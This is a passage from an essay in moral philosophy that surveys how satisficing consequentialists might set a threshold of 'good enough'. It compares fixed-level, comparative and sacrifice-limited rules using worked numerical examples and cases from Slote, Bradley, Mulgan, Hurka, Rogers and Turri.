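# Setting the Threshold of Good Enough in Non-Maximizing Consequentialism

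## What a threshold of good enough has to settle

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. The best-known is utilitarianism, whose classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. They held that an act is right if and only if no other act available to the agent would bring about more good on balance, with everyone's good counting equally. Philosophers call this requirement *maximizing*. Some consequentialists reject it and hold that an act can be right if it does enough good, even when the agent could have done more. Their difficulty is to say how much is enough.

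A philosopher can give up maximizing and remain a consequentialist. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists eleven claims that classic utilitarians combined, including that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that rightness depends on which consequences are best, as opposed to satisfactory or merely better than the status quo. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can drop the claim about the best consequences and keep the others.

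### The complaint that maximizing asks too much

The usual reason for dropping the maximizing requirement is the demandingness objection. In Sinnott-Armstrong's example, someone can spend $100 on new shoes to replace a dirty but serviceable pair, or give it to a charity that could use it to save a life. Giving the money away does more good, so on a maximizing view buying the shoes is wrong. Thomas Hurka (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, adds that an evening of television is wrong if the viewer could do more good at a food bank, and that volunteering at the food bank is wrong if delivering medical aid in Africa would do more good. A maximizing view also requires people to keep giving as long as each gift helps the recipient more than it harms the giver, which can bring the giver down to the recipient's level of welfare. It even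 requires an agent to die if that is the only way to save two strangers.

The objection concerns the structure of the theory as well as the size of these sacrifices. Ordinary moral thought treats some acts as required, meaning that it is wrong to omit them, and many more as permissible, meaning only that it is not wrong to do them. It counts some permissible acts as supererogatory, which David Heyd, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), defines roughly as morally good although not strictly required. The revised entry traces the word to a Latin root that means paying out more than is due. Turri, in *Satisficing*, gives the example of donating income to famine relief. Giving five percent is not wrong, giving fifty percent is also permissible, and fifty is obviously better than five. A maximizer cannot accept all three claims, because if only the best act is permissible,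 nobody can do better than morality requires.

In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell advises critics of maximizing to object to its structure rather than to the size of the sacrifice it demands. That seems right, because the objection about sacrifice has met serious replies. Some utilitarians accept the demands and conclude that most of what most people do is wrong. David Sobel replies that people who make this objection count what the rich would lose by giving but ignore what the poor lose when the rich keep their money. Alastair Norcross suspects that the intuition behind the objection serves the interests of the people who have it. Defenders of the objection answer that a duty falls on the agent, so only the agent's burdens bear on whether the duty is too demanding, but the dispute continues. The structural objection does not depend on sympathy for the affluent.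 Chappell cites Peter Railton's remark that ordinary usage does not place the boundary of wrongness infinitesimally below the best possible act, and asks the reader to imagine someone getting upset about a lost penny in Utopia.

### Slote's proposal

In 1984, Michael Slote argued that an act can be morally right because its consequences are good enough, even if the agent could have produced better ones. He borrowed the word *satisficing* from economics, where Herbert Simon had used it for settling on a good enough option instead of looking for the best one.

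In one of his cases, a car breaks down late in the evening outside a motel with separate cabins. The family of four in the car has no money for a room, and the manager decides to put them up for free. She goes down the list of empty cabins and gives them the first one that is in good repair and large enough, without checking whether there is a better one further down. She may well have done less good than she could have, but it is hard to believe that she has done anything wrong.

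The case does not settle why the manager may stop there. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, distinguishes two people who choose less than the best. Mary wants to bring about as much good as she can, but she turns down the better option because she would have to give up something else she cares about. Suzy turns it down because the lesser option already gives her everything she was aiming at. If the manager stops reading because it is late and the list is long, she resembles Mary. She would resemble Suzy if she had all the cabins ranked in front of her and every key within reach, and handed over the key to a lesser cabin because it would do.

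Tucker argues that the usual examples, including Slote's, show at most that one or the other kind of choice can be appropriate, and that nearly everyone who has claimed to defend satisficing has in fact defended choices like Mary's. Readers disagree about which kind Slote had in mind. Chappell takes Slote to permit picking a worse option even when doing so saves no cost, while Tucker reads Slote's 1989 book as defending something much closer to Mary's choice. The distinction matters in practice because, if cost justifies stopping short of the best, the permission should end when the cost does.

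### A threshold as a rule

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show that a very large class of moral theories can be represented by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. To state the competing views in one form, each theory can be treated as a rule that takes the set of options in a choice, S, and returns the subset of permitted options, P(S). Any option outside P(S) is wrong. An option is required if it is the only member of P(S), and supererogatory if it belongs to P(S) and is better than the least good option in P(S).

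Let V(a) be the outcome value of option a: how good the world is, for everyone together, if the agent does a. The two main rules are then:

- Maximizing: P(S) contains each option a in S for which V(a) ≥ V(b) for every option b in S.
- Satisficing, in its simplest form: P(S) contains each option a in S for which V(a) ≥ t.

The number t is the threshold that separates acts that are good enough from acts that are not. It may be the same in every choice or depend on the options in S. Maximizing is the limiting case in which t equals the value of the best option in S. Slote mentions, for comparison, a view at the opposite limit, on which only the worst option is wrong.

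Suppose an agent comes across people in need and has six options. Burden means the welfare that the agent loses by acting. Outcome value covers everyone, including the agent, so the burden is already subtracted from it.

| Option | Outcome value | Burden | Permissible under maximizing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfere | 20 | 0 | No |
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | No |
| Small help | 60 | 2 | No |
| Wasteful help | 70 | 5 | No |
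| Efficient help | 90 | 5 | No |
| Great sacrifice | 100 | 20 | Yes |

Maximizing permits only the great sacrifice. Efficient help achieves 90 of the possible 100 at a quarter of the burden, but on this view it is wrong, just as interfering is. If the two columns use the same unit, moving from efficient help to the great sacrifice adds 15 to the agent's burden and raises the total by 10, so other people must gain 25. A maximizer thinks this exchange is good and therefore required. Someone moved by the demandingness objection can agree that it is good but deny that the agent has to make it.

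Under a satisficing rule with t = 60, small help is instead the least that the agent may do, and the three options below it in the table count as supererogatory. This fits ordinary judgment well for the great sacrifice and efficient help, but not for wasteful help. Wasteful help and efficient help both burden the agent by 5 units, but wasteful help leaves the world 20 units worse. An agent who picks it incurs a *gratuitous loss*, a worse outcome when a better one would have been no more burdensome. The rule permits this and even counts it as supererogatory. Interfering is also a gratuitous loss, since doing nothing is equally free of burden and leaves the world at 40 instead of 20. A threshold of 60 forbids interfering, but a threshold of 20 would permit it.

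One of the most damaging charges against satisficing is that it permits gratuitous loss. Chappell retells a case of Tim Mulgan's in which Achilles can magically lift any number of people out of poverty, but deliberately names a number smaller than the number of poor people and declares the result good enough. Hurka reaches the same verdict with a case in which someone could improve a situation by pushing a button, without any sacrifice. If the situation is already good enough, a satisficer has no duty to push it.

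Hurka also makes the opposite charge, that the threshold can demand too much. Suppose an agent can save six people by dying, and the threshold is two thirds of the good the agent can do. The agent does not have to die to save all six. But if the agent could also save just four of them by dying, the threshold may require that sacrifice. Both this harshness and the rule's laxity when helping takes no sacrifice arise because the rule ignores how much the agent must give up. Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, goes further and denies that satisficing consequentialism is any less demanding than maximizing consequentialism.

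Not everyone thinks that gratuitous loss is a decisive objection to the idea. Tucker finds that the three best-known objections to Suzy's kind of choice all fail, but he also finds no good argument in favour of such choices, so he calls the result a stalemate. Chappell's response is more common. He holds that a consequentialist should never permit a gratuitous loss, and looks for a threshold that excludes it.

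### What anyone who proposes a threshold must fix

Before anyone can apply the rule "do enough good", whoever proposes a threshold has to settle what quantity it measures, from what reference point, and over what unit of conduct. They then have to choose the number and say who may set and change it.

A theory must first settle what its threshold measures. *When Enough Is Not Enough* (Weber 2025) sorts the existing proposals this way. Slote's threshold is an amount of utility, or outcome value, while Chappell's is an amount of burden. Weber rejects both and proposes that the ratio of value to burden should be high enough. In the example, a floor of 60 on outcome value permits four of the six options. If the agent must instead do as much good as possible beneath a ceiling of 5 on required burden, efficient help becomes the minimum and the great sacrifice is the only option beyond duty. Small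 help and wasteful help meet the floor on value but fail this second test.

A threshold on outcome value also needs a point of reference. Turri asks whether every act must reach an absolute minimum or whether the threshold moves with the quality of the available options. Hurka's two senses of "good enough" correspond to these alternatives. In one sense, an outcome is good enough if the people in it, or a reasonable proportion of them, lead reasonably good lives by absolute standards. In the other, it is good enough if the agent has made a reasonable share, such as two thirds, of the largest improvement possible. Whether an act passes can depend on what the share is a share of. In the example, two thirds of the best outcome's value is about 67, so wasteful help, at 70, passes. But the largest improvement on doing nothing is 60, from 40 to 100, and two thirds of that is 40, which puts the threshold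 at 80, so wasteful help fails. Sinnott-Armstrong describes another view, progressive consequentialism, which requires only that the agent leave the world better than it would have been had the agent done nothing, so small help is enough.

It matters whether the threshold applies to each act or to a series of acts, because modest demands add up. In the example, one act of efficient help imposes a burden of 5 on the agent. Ten such acts, for ten groups of people in need, impose a burden of 50, two and a half times that of the great sacrifice. A ceiling of 5 on each act requires the agent to perform all ten, whereas a ceiling of 20 on the whole series lets the agent stop after four. Hurka describes the same problem with donations, where someone who has given $1,000 to save one person from starving faces an equally strong case for giving the next $1,000, and the $1,000 after that.

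A threshold theory also has to explain why the number is, say, two thirds and not three fifths. Norcross and other *scalar* consequentialists avoid the question by ranking acts as better or worse without dividing them into right and wrong. Anyone who does draw a line has to explain what an act gains by meeting it. Chappell asks, "good enough to secure what status, exactly?", and answers that the line marks minimal decency, the level below which an agent deserves blame. This answer doesn't supply a number, but it does indicate what sort of evidence would count for or against one.

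Under maximizing, the options and their values determine the cutoff, so nobody has to choose it. Somebody has to set an adjustable threshold, and the agent is an awkward candidate because they have an obvious interest in a low one. Norcross's suspicion about self-serving intuitions applies here at least as strongly as to the original complaint. Chappell does not believe that theory will settle the whole decision for people either. The agent might adopt any standard on a continuous range from minimal decency to the best they can do, and although aiming higher is better, he finds no authoritative standard for how high to aim.

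## A fixed level of value

The simplest threshold is a single level of outcome value that applies in every choice. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, calls this absolute-level satisficing. The usual statement of the rule comes from Ben Bradley's 2006 article *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, which Rogers (2010) quotes and tries to answer in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*. Under this rule, an act is right if and only if it either has a utility of at least some fixed number n or maximizes utility. This is the simple satisficing rule, V(a) ≥ t, with t fixed at n, plus a clause that always permits the best option.

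The clause about maximizing matters when the options are all poor. Without it, an agent who could not reach n would act wrongly whatever they did. (The level has a separate advantage where no option is best, since an agent can still reach n.) In the six-option example, the rule gives these results:

| Level n | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| 20 | All six, including interfering |
| 50 | Small help, wasteful help, efficient help, great sacrifice |
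| 120 | Great sacrifice only |

At a level of 120, the rule is the same as maximizing, and the agent must take on the full burden of 20. A level of 80 looks more sensible because it permits only efficient help and the great sacrifice, but what it permits can change with events elsewhere in the world. If good news elsewhere adds 60 to all six outcome values, interfering scores 80 and becomes permissible, even though each option still helps or harms the same people by the same amount. If bad news subtracts 30 instead, the great sacrifice scores only 70, no option reaches the level, and the agent must make the great sacrifice.

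Hurka points out that the rule coincides with maximizing when a situation is far below the level and will stay there whatever the agent does, and that the agent has no duty to improve a situation already above the level. So the rule gives no relief where things are worst, which is where people most often complain that maximizing demands too much. *Accommodating Options*, a paper on how moral theories can permit less than the best, gives an extreme case. If all the options fall below the level, an agent must die to save one other person who would be a single unit better off.

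### What has to reach the level

So far n has applied to the value of the world as a whole. It could also apply to what an act produces, or to the welfare of each person separately. Bradley objects to all three versions.

In Bradley's best-known case, which concerns what an act produces, an agent can stay on the couch, yielding 100 units of good, or get up and interfere, yielding 20. If the threshold n is 20, both acts are right. Bradley calls the interference a gratuitous prevention of goodness, meaning that the agent has no reason for it. Raising n does not solve the problem, because for any n someone can describe a case in which doing nothing yields far more than n and interfering yields exactly n.

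When the level applies to the whole situation after the act, value that was already there counts towards it. An agent in a flourishing world may then destroy a good deal of value for no reason, provided that what remains is worth at least n. Turri's *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* works through a worse case, which comes from Tim Mulgan. A trolley with ten passengers is heading for a cliff, and Mary is on a bridge with two sandbags and a bystander named Bob. The heavy sandbag would save all ten passengers, and the light one would save eight. If she shoots Bob, his body will stop the trolley and all ten will live. None of these acts requires a sacrifice from Mary. Counting Bob, eleven people survive if she throws the heavy bag, ten if she shoots him and nine if she throws the light bag. Any level low enough to permit throwing the light bag therefore also permits shooting Bob.

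Maximizers also have to defend some killings, but Slater points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that they can at least reply that the killing had the best consequences. A satisficer who permits Mary to shoot Bob can't say that, because throwing the heavy sandbag would have been better. Turri answers that throwing the light bag was never good enough. On his account, a good enough outcome has to match or beat anything the agent could have achieved without giving up something that matters appreciably to them. This gives the right verdict on Mary, but the standard is no longer a fixed level, because it depends on her options and what she would have to give up to take them.

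Another way to deal with the couch case is to measure only the difference that the agent makes. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, calls this the agent's contribution and distinguishes it from the outcome. Interfering from the couch contributes −80, so it falls short of any required level of zero or more, and news from elsewhere no longer changes the verdict. But this does not help with Achilles, who can lift any number of people out of poverty by typing the number into a computer. Let G be the contribution that morality requires and g the good of lifting one person out of poverty. Achilles has done enough if he types any number m for which mg ≥ G. If G is 1,000 and g is 2, he may type 500 and leave, whether 600 people are poor or 600 million. Mulgan considers raising G until Achilles has to rescue nearly everyone, but then the rule would no longer be less demanding than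 maximizing, as it was meant to be.

Achilles also lacks a good reason for stopping. Slote suggests that someone might turn down a larger benefit for themselves because they don't need more or because they are satisfied with what they have. Mulgan argues that neither reason carries over to morality. Achilles himself may not need more people to escape poverty, but that is irrelevant because the people he leaves behind do need to escape it. The absence of need would excuse him only if nobody needed more.

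### A level for each person

That suggests applying the level to each person separately. An act would then be right if it left everyone it could benefit with a welfare of at least n, or if it maximized. Mulgan tests this on one of Slote's stories. A warrior named Eric dies, and the gods in Valhalla grant him a wish. He asks them to make his family and their descendants fairly well off. When they ask whether he means as well off as possible, he says that fairly well off is enough. Slote thinks Eric has done nothing wrong. But Eric has asked for nothing for anyone outside his family, including people who live in misery. If he must do enough for each person he could help, he has to ask the gods to make everyone who will ever live fairly well off.

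Eric could do this without sacrifice, because the gods would do the work. Other people would have to do it themselves, and there would always be someone below the level whom they could help. Mulgan concludes that this standard would in practice be just as demanding as maximizing. Lowering n until few people fall below it would remove most of these demands, but it would expose the rule to Bradley's objection. If n is 30 and two neighbours each have a welfare of 90, the rule permits an agent to reduce both of them to 30 for no reason. Bradley's own example involves killing. He admits that a dead person's welfare level is unclear, but notes that the example could be changed. Rogers suggests that the changed example would presumably involve severe harm.

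A level somewhere in the middle doesn't avoid the dilemma. Agents would still face demands with no clear end to help the people below it, and would still be permitted to harm the people above it needlessly.

### Rogers's repair

Rogers keeps the level but stops treating it as sufficient. *Accommodating Options* quotes his final principle in full. An act is right if it maximizes utility, or if it meets all of these conditions:

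- The value of the situation after the act is at least n.
- That value is no lower than the value of the situation before the act.
- Every better alternative either would leave the agent significantly worse off than before or would not lead to an appreciably better situation.

If the situation's value is already 100 when the agent gets up from the couch, the ban on making the situation worse is enough to forbid interfering, but it isn't enough when the good has yet to arrive. In one of Rogers's cases, Smith eats a cookie, although he would have had the same pleasure, and other people would have had more, if he had left it alone. The situation is no worse than it was before he ate it, but he has prevented some good for no reason. The condition about better alternatives forbids this if the lost pleasure is appreciable, because Smith would have been no worse off leaving the cookie alone.

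Rogers uses the words "significantly" and "appreciably" to deal with two further problems. Bradley had already rejected a rule that lets an agent do less than the best whenever the best requires a sacrifice, because some sacrifices are too small to justify what others lose. Rogers therefore uses "significantly" to compare the size of the sacrifice with what is at stake, though he admits that he has no precise way of doing so. "Appreciably" covers cases like that of Trent, who is relaxing on a bench and would get slightly more pleasure from a candy bar. Buying one would not make him worse off overall, but he would have to get up, walk to the snack stand and ask for it. Because the extra pleasure is so slight, he may stay where he is.

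In the six-option example, suppose that n is 50, the world stands at 40 beforehand, a burden of 5 is not significant given the good it does, and a burden of 20 is. Interfering and doing nothing fall short of the level. Small help and wasteful help are wrong because efficient help is appreciably better than either, at no significant burden. The repaired rule therefore permits only efficient help and the great sacrifice, which is a much better result than the plain rule gives at the same level.

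The result depends on the burden of 5 not being significant. The principle compares the agent's welfare after the better act with their welfare before it, not with their welfare after the act they chose. If a loss of 5 is significant, the agent can cite it as a reason not to give efficient help and then give wasteful help, which involves the same loss. In that case, the principle again permits the gratuitous loss. Comparing the burdens of the two acts would fix this.

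*Accommodating Options* also objects that the principle interferes with choices that affect only the agent. Under the principle, someone who rushes at the gym and tears a muscle has acted morally wrongly by making the situation worse, and should feel guilty as well as foolish. Someone choosing between solo holidays in Fiji and Belgium must go to Fiji if they would enjoy it appreciably more. It would even be wrong for them to give up Fiji to pay for a friend's trip to Belgium, if the friend would enjoy Belgium appreciably less. A consequentialist could accept these verdicts on the ground that lost happiness matters whoever loses it. That reply is harder for Rogers, who set out to accommodate common-sense judgments about particular cases.

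Under the plain rule, reaching n was enough to make an act right. Under Rogers's repaired rule, an act that reaches n must also pass two more tests, so deleting n would not make any permissible act wrong. The size of the sacrifice or the smallness of the gain excuses an agent from doing more. The only effect of n is to remove that excuse when the available outcomes fall below it. The agent then has to maximize whatever the sacrifice, as in the case of dying for a single unit of good. The rule also gives no guidance on where to set n, so the objection that the number is arbitrary remains.

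### Contentment and achievement

The objections so far treat outcome value as a single quantity. Hurka argues that whether a fixed level is plausible depends on what the value consists of. He distinguishes subjective goods, such as pleasure and contentment, from objective goods, such as knowledge and achievement, which are valuable regardless of how much the person wants or enjoys them. Both kinds are compatible with either satisficing or maximizing, but he thinks intuition favours a fixed level for subjective goods and maximizing for objective ones.

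Hurka supports the first half of this view with an example from Slote. Someone has had a good lunch and is not hungry, but could still enjoy a chocolate bar, and free ones are nearby. It is hard to believe that they act wrongly by not getting one, or that a bystander acts wrongly by not fetching it for them. If the person were miserable, the bystander would have to help. Hurka thinks the duty is to make people reasonably happy where possible, not ecstatic.

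Achievement seems different, because a Bach or an Einstein could pass any ordinary fixed level with a small effort and would then have no duty to develop their talents further. Hurka finds this unacceptable and thinks that more talented people have, if anything, a stronger duty. He believes this judgment doesn't depend on the music that other people would lose, since it survives when we consider only Bach's duty to develop his own gifts. Setting the level high enough to challenge Bach would not help, because hardly anyone else would ever reach it.

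The snack example is less decisive than it looks because very little is at stake in it. Trent's candy bar example shows that a rule about trivial gains leads to the same conclusion without appealing to contentment. The two explanations lead to different conclusions when someone could make contented people much happier without any sacrifice. If contentment ends the duty, that person has no obligation to do so, whereas Rogers's principle requires it.

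The Bach example has a different weakness. It concerns a duty to oneself, and many people doubt that there is a duty to develop one's talents. A fixed level of objective goods is easier to accept as a standard for what a society owes its members. Hurka cites Martha Nussbaum's view that the aim is to get more citizens across a threshold of capability, not to improve the condition of those already past it. He rejects this as a reading of Aristotle, but the position is coherent whether or not Aristotle held it.

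The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a deeper reason why a duty might stop at a certain level. He calls a principle satiable if it can be fulfilled completely, and insatiable if it can always be fulfilled to a higher degree (Edward 2022, *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*). The principle of making people happy is satiable, but the principle of maximizing pleasure is not. Raz thinks all fundamental moral principles are satiable. Hurka accepts the weaker claim that, although a happy person can always become happier, there is no moral demand to make them so.

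Edward argues that Raz cannot consistently hold his general claim. In a later paper, Raz discusses a lifeguard who can save either three people or two others, but not all five. Raz says that there is reason to save all five, and that the lifeguard should save the three because this comes closer to doing everything that reason requires. Edward replies that anyone who accepts impossible demands must also be open to insatiable principles. That doesn't seem to follow, because the demand to save five people is fully met once all five are saved, even if this lifeguard cannot save them all. The lifeguard is like the agent with n at 120, who cannot reach the level and has to get as close to it as possible.

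If Hurka is even roughly right, no single n can be correct for outcome value as a whole, because a total that mixes contentment with achievement has no point beyond which nothing more is required. The level would have to apply to contentment alone, and to each person separately, since one person's contentment doesn't relieve another's misery. But Mulgan found that version as demanding as maximizing as long as there are miserable people the agent can help.

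## A share of the best available outcome

In what Hurka calls comparative satisficing, the threshold moves with the options, so an outcome is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best one the agent could bring about. The agent has to make only part of the improvement within reach, even in a bleak situation, where a fixed level would give no relief. The same requirement applies in a flourishing situation, where a fixed level would let the agent do nothing. According to Slater, Slote suggested that a percentage or some other mathematical function could determine how close is close enough.

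### Four measures of closeness

Peter Vallentyne, in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006), mentions two such functions, a percentage of the best value and a percentile of the options. He uses 80 as the figure in both and does not choose between them. Two other obvious candidates are a share of the range from worst to best and a fixed distance from the best. If B is the value of the best option and W the value of the worst, an option a is permissible under each rule when:

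- Percentage of the best: V(a) ≥ 0.8 × B.
- Share of the range: V(a) ≥ B − ¼ × (B − W).
- Fixed distance: V(a) ≥ B − 20.
- Percentile: a is at least as good as 80 percent of the options, counting itself.

In the six-option example, B is 100 and W is 20, so the first three rules all put the threshold at 80. Under the percentile rule, efficient help passes because it is at least as good as five of the six options, and wasteful help fails because it is at least as good as only four. All four rules therefore permit efficient help and the great sacrifice and forbid the rest. They come apart when the choice changes:

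| Change to the example | Percentage of the best | Share of the range | Fixed distance | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 300 to every value | All six | Same two | Same two | Same two |
| Subtract 200 from every value | None | Same two | Same two | Same two |
| Add an option worth −100 | Same two | Small and wasteful help as well | Same two | Same two |
| Multiply every value by ten | Same two | Same two | Great sacrifice only | Same two |
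| Divide every value by ten | Same two | Same two | All six | Same two |
| Add a second way to make the great sacrifice | Same two | Same two | Same two | Great sacrifice only |

The percentage rule fails when every outcome is bad. If the best outcome is worth −100, 80 percent of it is −80, which is better than the best. No option reaches the threshold, so the agent acts wrongly whatever they do. A clause that always permits the best option would prevent this, but the rule would then be the same as maximizing in these cases, where a comparative threshold was supposed to require less. The rule is too lenient when every outcome is very good. If the best outcome is worth 100 and interfering is worth 20, adding 300 to every value raises the threshold from 80 to 320, and interfering now meets it. The agent can do no more or less for anyone than before, but is now permitted to make things worse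 for no reason.

The range rule is unaffected by such changes because adding the same amount to every value shifts the best and the worst equally. Its weakness is that it depends on the worst option. In the original example the range is 80, so the agent may fall short of the best by 20. An extra option worth −100 increases the range to 200 and the permitted shortfall to 50, which lowers the threshold from 80 to 50. Small help then becomes permissible because the agent could have done something terrible that nobody was considering. If the extra option were worth −300, the threshold would be zero and even interfering would be permissible. This is a serious defect in practice because almost anyone with a car or a box of matches could do something terrible.

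Measuring the range over permissible options only would be circular, because the rule is supposed to determine which options are permissible. Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't help. The first pass leaves efficient help at 90 and the great sacrifice at 100. A quarter of that range is 2.5, so the second pass sets the threshold at 97.5 and permits only the great sacrifice.

A fixed distance avoids the problem, because the threshold depends only on the best option, but it ignores how much is at stake. If the options range in value from 2 to 10, a permitted shortfall of 20 lets the agent do anything. The same shortfall forbids efficient help when the values range from 200 to 1,000, because that help falls 100 short of the best option. A very small distance is more defensible. It would excuse an agent for failing to pick up a lost penny, much as Rogers's word "appreciably" does, but it would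 hardly reduce moral requirements when lives are at stake.

The percentile rule needs only a ranking of the options, so it works even if nobody can say how much better one outcome is than another. It also addresses one of Vallentyne's complaints about maximizing, that maximizing leaves people too little freedom to choose among their options, because the rule guarantees that about a fifth of them are permissible. But the verdicts depend on how we count options. If making the great sacrifice by cheque and making it by bank transfer count as two options, efficient help is at least as good as only five of the seven options, or 71 percent, and becomes wrong.

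Having many permissible options also does not guarantee the agent a light burden. Vallentyne gives the example of a deliberately absurd theory that permits only the 30 percent of options that are worst for the agent. This theory leaves the agent plenty of freedom but still demands excessive sacrifice. The top fifth of options by outcome value could be just as ruinous for the agent.

### A share of the improvement

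Hurka's version of the comparative view requires a share of the largest improvement the agent can make, which avoids some of these difficulties. In the example, a share of three quarters puts the threshold at 85. Good or bad events elsewhere don't change which options are good enough, and neither does adding an option worth −100. But the rule needs an account of the baseline from which to measure improvement.

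Setting the threshold as a share of the best available outcome also does little about demandingness. Mulgan tests theories on a character called Affluent, who already gives a significant amount to charity. She has enough money left for either her children's music lessons or another donation, and the donation would do far more good. If the threshold is 80 percent of the value of the whole world, neither option makes a noticeable difference to the total, so she may do almost anything. If the threshold is 80 percent of the improvement she can make, she has to give up the lessons unless they would do at least 80 percent as much good as the donation.

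The range rule is no less demanding. When there are only two options, the worse one is at the bottom of the range, so any rule that permits a shortfall of less than the whole range requires the better one. The 80th-percentile rule also requires the better one, because the worse option is at least as good as only 50% of the options. When the only options are keeping something and giving it away, both rules amount to maximizing.

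### Mulgan's trolley case

Mulgan's story of Mary, who can stop a trolley with a sandbag or with Bob's body, is a harder test. Turri describes a further option in which Mary throws Bob off the bridge, the trolley kills him, and one passenger falls out and dies. If she does nothing, all ten passengers die and Bob lives.

Slater estimates that shooting Bob secures 90 percent of the possible good, assuming that each person would contribute about equally to the general good and that the murder has no other bad effects. Subtracting Bob's death from the passengers saved gives these results:

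| Mary's act | Net lives saved | Share of the largest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | 10 | 100% |
| Shoot Bob | 9 | 90% |
| Throw the light sandbag | 8 | 80% |
| Throw Bob | 8 | 80% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% |

A rule that requires 80 percent of the improvement permits both ways of killing Bob. The result is stranger at 90 percent, because Mary may then shoot Bob but may not throw the light sandbag. The percentile rule at 80 gives the same verdict, since shooting Bob is at least as good as four of her five options.

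A threshold above 90 percent would forbid this shooting, but any threshold below 100 percent would permit the murder if the trolley carried enough passengers. With a hundred passengers, shooting Bob secures 99 percent of the good.

A fixed distance does better here. Shooting Bob is always exactly one life worse than throwing the heavy sandbag, so a permitted shortfall of less than one life forbids it however many passengers there are. But if an agent can save two strangers only by dying, refusing is also exactly one life worse than the best option. The same limit therefore requires the agent to die, which was one of the demands that led people to reject maximizing.

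The trouble comes from a principle that Vallentyne calls value promotion and includes in his definition of consequentialism: any option more valuable than a permissible one is also permissible. Every threshold on outcome value satisfies this principle, so none can permit the light sandbag and forbid the shooting. Vallentyne accepts that satisficing without constraints would permit mistreating others much more often than maximizing does. He responds by arguing that people have rights, such as a right not to be killed, that better consequences cannot simply override.

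Rights would protect Bob, but they make permissibility depend on something other than the value of outcomes, so Vallentyne presents them as a departure from standard forms of consequentialism. Even with rights added, an 80 percent rule still lets Mary leave two people to die when she could have saved them without any sacrifice, because throwing the light sandbag violates no right against being killed.

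Turri's condition on good enough outcomes rules out the light sandbag only because Mary can throw the heavy one without sacrifice. In a revised case he considers, Mary has a weak spine and throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyse her, so the condition no longer rules out the light one. He replies that the condition doesn't make the light sandbag good enough either, because it is only a necessary condition, and that he is not sure whether Mary must still throw the heavy one. This leaves the most important case undecided, because if paralysis is too much to ask and Mary may throw the light sandbag, value promotion again permits her to shoot Bob.

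### Leaving some of the pain

Hurka rejects comparative satisficing for pleasure and pain because he finds its results unacceptable, even in cases that involve no killing. Suppose someone is in intense pain and you can relieve all of it without giving anything up. Under a comparative threshold, you may stop after relieving a reasonable percentage of it. If many people are in pain, you may help only some of them.

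The objection is a case of gratuitous loss, but it also raises a problem specific to percentages. Under an 80 percent rule, a doctor whose patient has 100 units of pain may leave 20. If another patient starts with 20 units, the doctor must remove at least 16. So the doctor may leave the first patient with the same amount of pain that she would have to treat in the second. It's hard to see why having been in worse pain earlier should weaken someone's claim to relief now.

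The same thing happens with Achilles at his computer. A comparative rule improves on a fixed contribution because it requires more of him when more people are poor. If 600 million people are poor, an 80 percent rule requires him to type a number no lower than 480 million, but it still lets him leave 120 million in poverty for no reason.

Hurka thinks the comparative view is less counterintuitive for achievement, because it gives a Bach or an Einstein some duty to develop their talents beyond an ordinary level. Even there he prefers maximizing, and he observes that American military recruiters told people to be all they could be, not at least two thirds of it. But a slogan is weak evidence about duty, since it may express an ideal that people can fall short of without doing wrong.

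### Combining a share with a fixed level

Hurka reads Slote's writings as suggesting a theory that uses both kinds of threshold, so that an outcome is good enough if it either reaches a fixed level or comes reasonably close to the best. A stricter theory would require both, but would always permit the best option.

Suppose the fixed level is 60 and the comparative part is the range rule, with a permitted shortfall of a quarter of the range. If bad news lowers every value in the six-option example by 50, the best option is worth only 50, so no option reaches the fixed level. Efficient help, at 40, still clears the comparative threshold of 30, so the either-or theory permits it, while the stricter theory requires the great sacrifice. If good news instead raises every value by 60, every option clears the fixed level, and the either-or theory permits all six, including interfering. The stricter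 theory still applies the comparative threshold, now 140, and permits only efficient help and the great sacrifice.

So the either-or theory is less demanding in bad situations but has the faults of both its parts. It permits needless harm in a flourishing world and lets the doctor leave some of the pain. The stricter theory avoids Hurka's objection as long as the patient is below the fixed level, because the doctor cannot then stop at a percentage of the best available outcome. But it loses the leniency in bad situations that made a comparative threshold attractive. Neither theory's threshold depends on what the agent has to sacrifice.

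### Knowing where the threshold is

The manager in Slote's motel example could stop at the first suitable cabin because she judged each one against a fixed standard. With a comparative threshold, she would not know when to stop, because she cannot tell whether a cabin is close to the best without knowing how good the best one is. By the time she has found out, she could simply offer the best cabin.

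This removes one of the main practical reasons for satisficing. Mulgan distinguishes strategic satisficing, where an agent settles for a good enough option because searching for the best would do less good overall, from blatant satisficing, where the agent already knows which option is best and chooses another. Many maximizers accept the strategic kind. A comparative threshold is easiest to apply to the blatant kind, which most needs a defence.

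The difficulty is sometimes less serious than it sounds, because knowing an upper limit can be enough. If the manager knows that no cabin is worth more than 100, a cabin worth 80 must pass an 80 percent test. Where the value of the options has no upper limit, there may be no best option to take a share of. The percentile rule can also work with a sample. An agent who draws 14 options at random from a long list and takes the best of them has about a 96 percent chance of getting one in the top fifth, even without seeing the rest.

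A defender can also say that the threshold determines which acts are right, whether or not the agent can tell. Maximizers say the same about the best option. Another possibility, suggested by Turri, is to judge acts by their expected outcomes from the agent's point of view. That makes the rule easier to follow, but ignorance lowers the threshold if only the options the agent knows about count. Someone who has never heard of efficient help or the great sacrifice thinks the best available outcome is worth 70. An 80 percent rule then sets the threshold at 56, and small help passes. An agent who suspected that better options existed would have a reason not to look for them.

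## A limit on the sacrifice or effort required

A threshold on outcome value does not depend on how much the agent has to give up. People who find maximizing too demanding usually object to that sacrifice, so some philosophers limit the agent's burden instead. The agent must then do as much good as they can within the limit, however much or little that is.

### Counting what the agent loses

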